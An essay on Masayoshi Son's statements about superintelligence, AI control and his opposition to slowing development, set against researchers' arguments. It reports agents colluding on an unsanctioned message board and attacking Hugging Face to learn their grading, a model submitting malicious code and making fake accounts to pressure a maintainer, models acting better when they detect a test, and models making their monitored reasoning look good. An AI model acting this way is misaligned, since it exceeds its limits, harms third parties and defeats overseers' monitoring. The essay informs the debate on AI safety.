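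Their examples also differ in how much influence the weaker party has over the stronger one. Babies have evolved a cry that their parents find almost impossible to ignore, and parents have evolved hormones and instincts that make them respond. A goldfish has no such influence over its owner, so it goes hungry if he gets bored.

Hinton's example also has weaknesses. Mothers mostly care for their own children, and they sometimes do terrible things to other people for their children's sake. Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, disagreed with him at the same conference and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Even a loving mother makes decisions for her child, but she expects the child to grow up and take over, whereas the humans in Son's goldfish comparison never would.

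### A tool, a colleague and a partner

Six months after telling Lee that people would become fish, Son wrote to his investors that ASI would not replace humans and called it "a tool, a colleague, and a partner in our evolution". The same wording appears in SoftBank Group's undated *Message from Chairman & CEO*. In a 2020 conversation with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, Son had already said that people would use AI as a tool "for our happiness", according to NVIDIA's blog. Huang added that humans would always be in the loop.

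These descriptions are hard to reconcile. A tool has no aims and its user decides what to do with it, whereas a colleague has aims and can argue about them, and a partner can leave. If humans are like goldfish compared to a superintelligence, they could not use it as a tool or work with it as a colleague.

Son's fish comparison and his description of superintelligence as a tool are compatible if the first is about ability and the second is about who decides. An army is much stronger than the government that commands it, but in stable democracies it still obeys. A superintelligence could also be 10,000 times more capable than people and still do what they asked, or stop when they told it to. But armies obey because of training, law, pay and the soldiers' own loyalties, and sometimes they stage a coup. Son would need to explain what would make a superintelligence obey.

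In Seoul he seemed to give up on the idea. He told Lee that people should move beyond "controlling, teaching, and managing AI" and think about how to live in harmony with it, because it would be so much smarter than them, according to an AI-assisted translation in The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Meets with Chairman Masayoshi Son on December 5*. Deep News' *South Korean President Meets SoftBank CEO to Discuss AI Collaboration* (2025) reports much the same. Harmony may be the best people can hope for with an AI that much smarter, but an AI they can't control, teach or manage is hardly their tool. By October 2026, in his Kyoto appeal to countries, Son was talking about control again, and in the Blackstone podcast he wanted people to teach AI agents how to behave.

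## What he calls dangerous, and why he opposes slowing down

Son has described the danger in much the same way since 2017, when he warned in Barcelona that people might misuse AI. Pressman reported him as saying that the danger would depend on how people reacted, and that if they used AI right, "it can be our partner". In his June 2026 letter, Son promised a happier humanity on the same condition.

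### The wrong hands

Son made his appeal for trust between countries on 4 October 2026 at the Science and Technology in Society forum in Kyoto, where he said superintelligence could become "super dangerous" in the wrong hands. According to Constantin, Bloomberg called the remark uncharacteristic and placed it in the context of recent security breaches by AI models.

In the best known of these breaches, in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The same month, during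 a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

Nobody was misusing the AI in either case. OpenAI and the British institute were testing what the models could do, and the models did things nobody had asked for. These were small losses of control, and keeping the models away from criminals and hostile governments would not have prevented either one.

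Son may have had this in mind. According to 卜, who relayed Bloomberg's report in Chinese, he also said that powerful AI models pose a far graver threat than conflict among humans. One country using superintelligence against another would still be a conflict among humans, so the contrast suggests that he sees the AI itself as a possible threat. But this is a translated paraphrase. His one direct quotation about the danger is about AI in somebody's hands, and none of his reported remarks describe an AI that people can't correct or stop.

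Misuse may also lead to loss of control. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that an agent trained and told to do harm would probably go beyond what its operator intended. Suppose a gang orders an agent to rob a bank, and the agent takes over a hospital's computers because it needs more processing power. The gang may be no more able to stop the agent than the hospital is. So even someone who mainly fears loss of control has reason to share Son's worry about AI falling into the wrong hands.

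Somebody also has to decide who can be trusted with superintelligence. Pachocki warned of an extreme concentration of power once a few people with a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts. Son wants SoftBank to be the world's leading provider of ASI, so he presumably trusts SoftBank with it, but other people may want a way to check whether that trust is justified.

Son reportedly said in Kyoto that AI would keep improving exponentially, and that from 2027 it would be ready to help robots and other devices act in the physical world. He did not ask anyone there to slow down.

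### His answer to OpenAI's chief scientist

On the Blackstone podcast, host Christine Anderson told Son that OpenAI had said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed, and asked whether he agreed.

She was paraphrasing the end of Pachocki's essay, which OpenAI published on 6 September 2026. Pachocki's wording was slightly milder and allowed for a little more time at full speed. He believed that no lab had solved these problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards. Three days later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company would slow or stop work on any system it could not make safe enough. He added that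 it had done so before and that its existing safety framework required it.

Son, who has put more money into OpenAI than into almost anything else, said he was not in favour of slowing down, because technical progress solves problems of this kind, according to Wallstreetcn. He wanted rules like those for cars, technology to fend off cyberattacks, and AI agents taught to be good. He also talked about stopping bad agents from misbehaving, which goes further than his remark about the wrong hands.

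The published accounts don't show whether the podcast or the Kyoto speech came first, so neither can be treated as a change of mind. Son must have recorded the podcast after Pachocki's essay appeared and before 13 October, when nextbigwhat summarised it, and he gave the Kyoto speech during the same five weeks. The two statements don't contradict each other, since a person can want countries to control superintelligence together and still want it soon.

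Pachocki's essay contains good evidence for Son's claim about progress. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which labs train a model towards the answers that people prefer. Labs used it to turn early language models into assistants. Another is chain-of-thought monitoring. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and a monitor can check the working for signs of a plan to cheat. This kind of monitoring would not be possible if labs had stopped before they built reasoning models.

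However, progress is now making that monitoring less reliable. Pachocki wrote that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. Labs have to supervise those messages, which gives models an incentive to make their reasoning look good. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing anything down. Son's argument depends on safety research staying ahead of capability, and Pachocki was not confident that it would.

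### Rules of the road

Son's examples of car rules were not drinking and driving, stopping at red lights and keeping to one side of the road. In July 2026 he had also likened doubts about an AI bubble to questioning the use of cars and planes, Newsday (2026) reported.

Countries wrote most of these rules after people had died. A car first killed a pedestrian in Britain in 1896, and Parliament didn't set a blood-alcohol limit for drivers until 1967. That was slow, but each crash killed only a few people, and everyone else was still there to improve the rules. Son expects superintelligence by 2028. As of 4 December 2026, the United States, where he is building many of his data centres, still had no law to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

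Many researchers doubt that people would get a second chance after a serious failure. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that people have to align a dangerously capable AI on the first try, because if they fail they won't be alive to try again. David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major model releases. After resigning in 2026, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that the period of trial and error was over and that people might not be able to correct the next mistake, according to a Chinese account, 报刊文摘's *孙正义突然警告* (2026). He thought OpenAI's practice of releasing models and fixing what went wrong could hardly cope with larger risks.

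So far companies have been able to correct their mistakes. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and monitored its models more closely, according to Lehane. Son would expect a society to learn this way. But lessons from a weak AI may not apply to a strong one. Developers can't learn how a model that can escape their computers would behave by studying one that can't, and by the time they find out, they may not be able to switch it off.

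Aviation is a better comparison than road traffic, and it counts against Son's argument. Regulators approve a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the United States grounded the aircraft for 20 months while engineers fixed it. The regulators were not opposing flying by doing so. A similar rule for AI would slow development by making a lab stop when its model did something seriously wrong, until the lab proved that it had fixed the cause.

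### Defending against cyberattacks

Son's second proposal, using AI to defend against cyberattacks, has more support among people who want to slow down. Pachocki said the need for defence was the strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, so defenders need the best models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have models as good. Lehane called this a limited period and warned that models from around the world, including ones anyone can download, would approach the abilities of today's best models.

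Whether speed helps depends on who speeds up. Suppose the best lab is six months ahead of the models criminals can get, and a hospital needs nine months to repair its systems, so it is exposed for three months. If every developer goes twice as fast, criminals catch up in three months and the hospital is exposed for six. If every developer goes half as fast, criminals take a year to catch up and the hospital finishes its repairs in time.

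If only the best lab slows down, criminals catch up sooner, so this is an argument against one lab slowing down by itself. It supports everyone going faster only if better AI also makes the repairs faster. Better AI may well do so, but a hospital with no money to replace old equipment would gain little.

### Teaching agents to be good

Son said that people must teach AI agents that attacks and other misconduct are bad, and create agents that are kind and make people happier. Labs already try to do this. In one of the two main methods that Pachocki described, an AI compares a model's actions with written principles and rewards the actions that fit. This works well on average but can fail in situations that training didn't cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits that went with the same values.

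The other way is to train a model on examples of good character and hope that it acts accordingly. But developers then train the model to achieve very hard goals, and it can learn to reinterpret its good principles to fit those goals, much as a person under pressure finds reasons why the rules don't apply.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute studied the failure of Claude Mythos 5. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked no less often. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. The model had already learned what Son wants people to teach it, but that did not prevent the attacks.

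The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access, so the result is a poor guide to what ordinary users would see. But models from more than one company had taken unsanctioned actions in the institute's cyber tests. The institute had recorded 19 such actions, most by Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

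Newer Claude models attacked less often, which is the kind of improvement Son predicts. Their output also described the situation as a test more often. Some of the improvement may occur only when the models detect a test, and the researchers' test can't easily separate this from improvement that would also occur elsewhere.

### The dispute over pace

While Son argued for speed, many of the people building AI asked for a way to slow it down. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, shortly after Anthropic made a similar statement, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary, Fortune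 (2026) reported. By September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described an existential debate inside OpenAI about how fast it could safely go.

SoftBank's shares fell 13.2% on 14 September after the heads of leading American AI companies warned of the need to slow down, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *SoftBank and Kioxia Drop on US AI Warnings* (2026). At SoftBank's June value of ¥37 trillion, that fall would be about ¥4.9 trillion, or $30 billion. It shows how much Son has to lose from a slowdown, whether or not one would make people safer.

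Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, spoke in Toronto in November of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. METR's finding about Hugging Face fits this worry, since the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was grading them.

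NVIDIA's Jensen Huang sides with Son. He thinks talk of doom has gone too far and engineering can solve the safety problems, according to a September headline in Wallstreetcn. NVIDIA sells the chips that AI runs on, so he has as much to lose from a slowdown as Son, but engineering has made plenty of technologies safe. Bridge builders, however, can calculate what load will break a bridge before they open it, whereas Pachocki wrote that AI is "grown more than designed" and that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations. Engineers may yet work this out, but Huang's argument doesn't show that they will do so before 2028.

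Delay also has a cost in lives, and this may be the best argument for Son's position. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose a superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is far more than Son promises. A one-year delay would then cost 60 million lives. If a superintelligence instead killed everyone, about 8.2 billion people would die. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of that happening by more than

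60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

If the superintelligence only cured cancer, which kills nearly 10 million people a year, the threshold would be about 0.12 percentage points. If Hinton is right that the risk of extinction is 10 to 20%, a year's delay would be justified if it removed a tenth of that risk. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero, as Son seems to, could reasonably refuse to wait. The calculation also assumes that researchers would use the year to make AI safer and that other developers would not overtake them.

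Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Son could fairly say that a company gains very little safety by slowing down alone. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, had argued for going further in August, when he told Axios that people would need "more than a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge of their civilisation. A joint slowdown would require rival countries to trust each other, or at least inspect each other's data centres. Son asked for that trust in Kyoto, but he doesn't want countries to use it to slow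 down.
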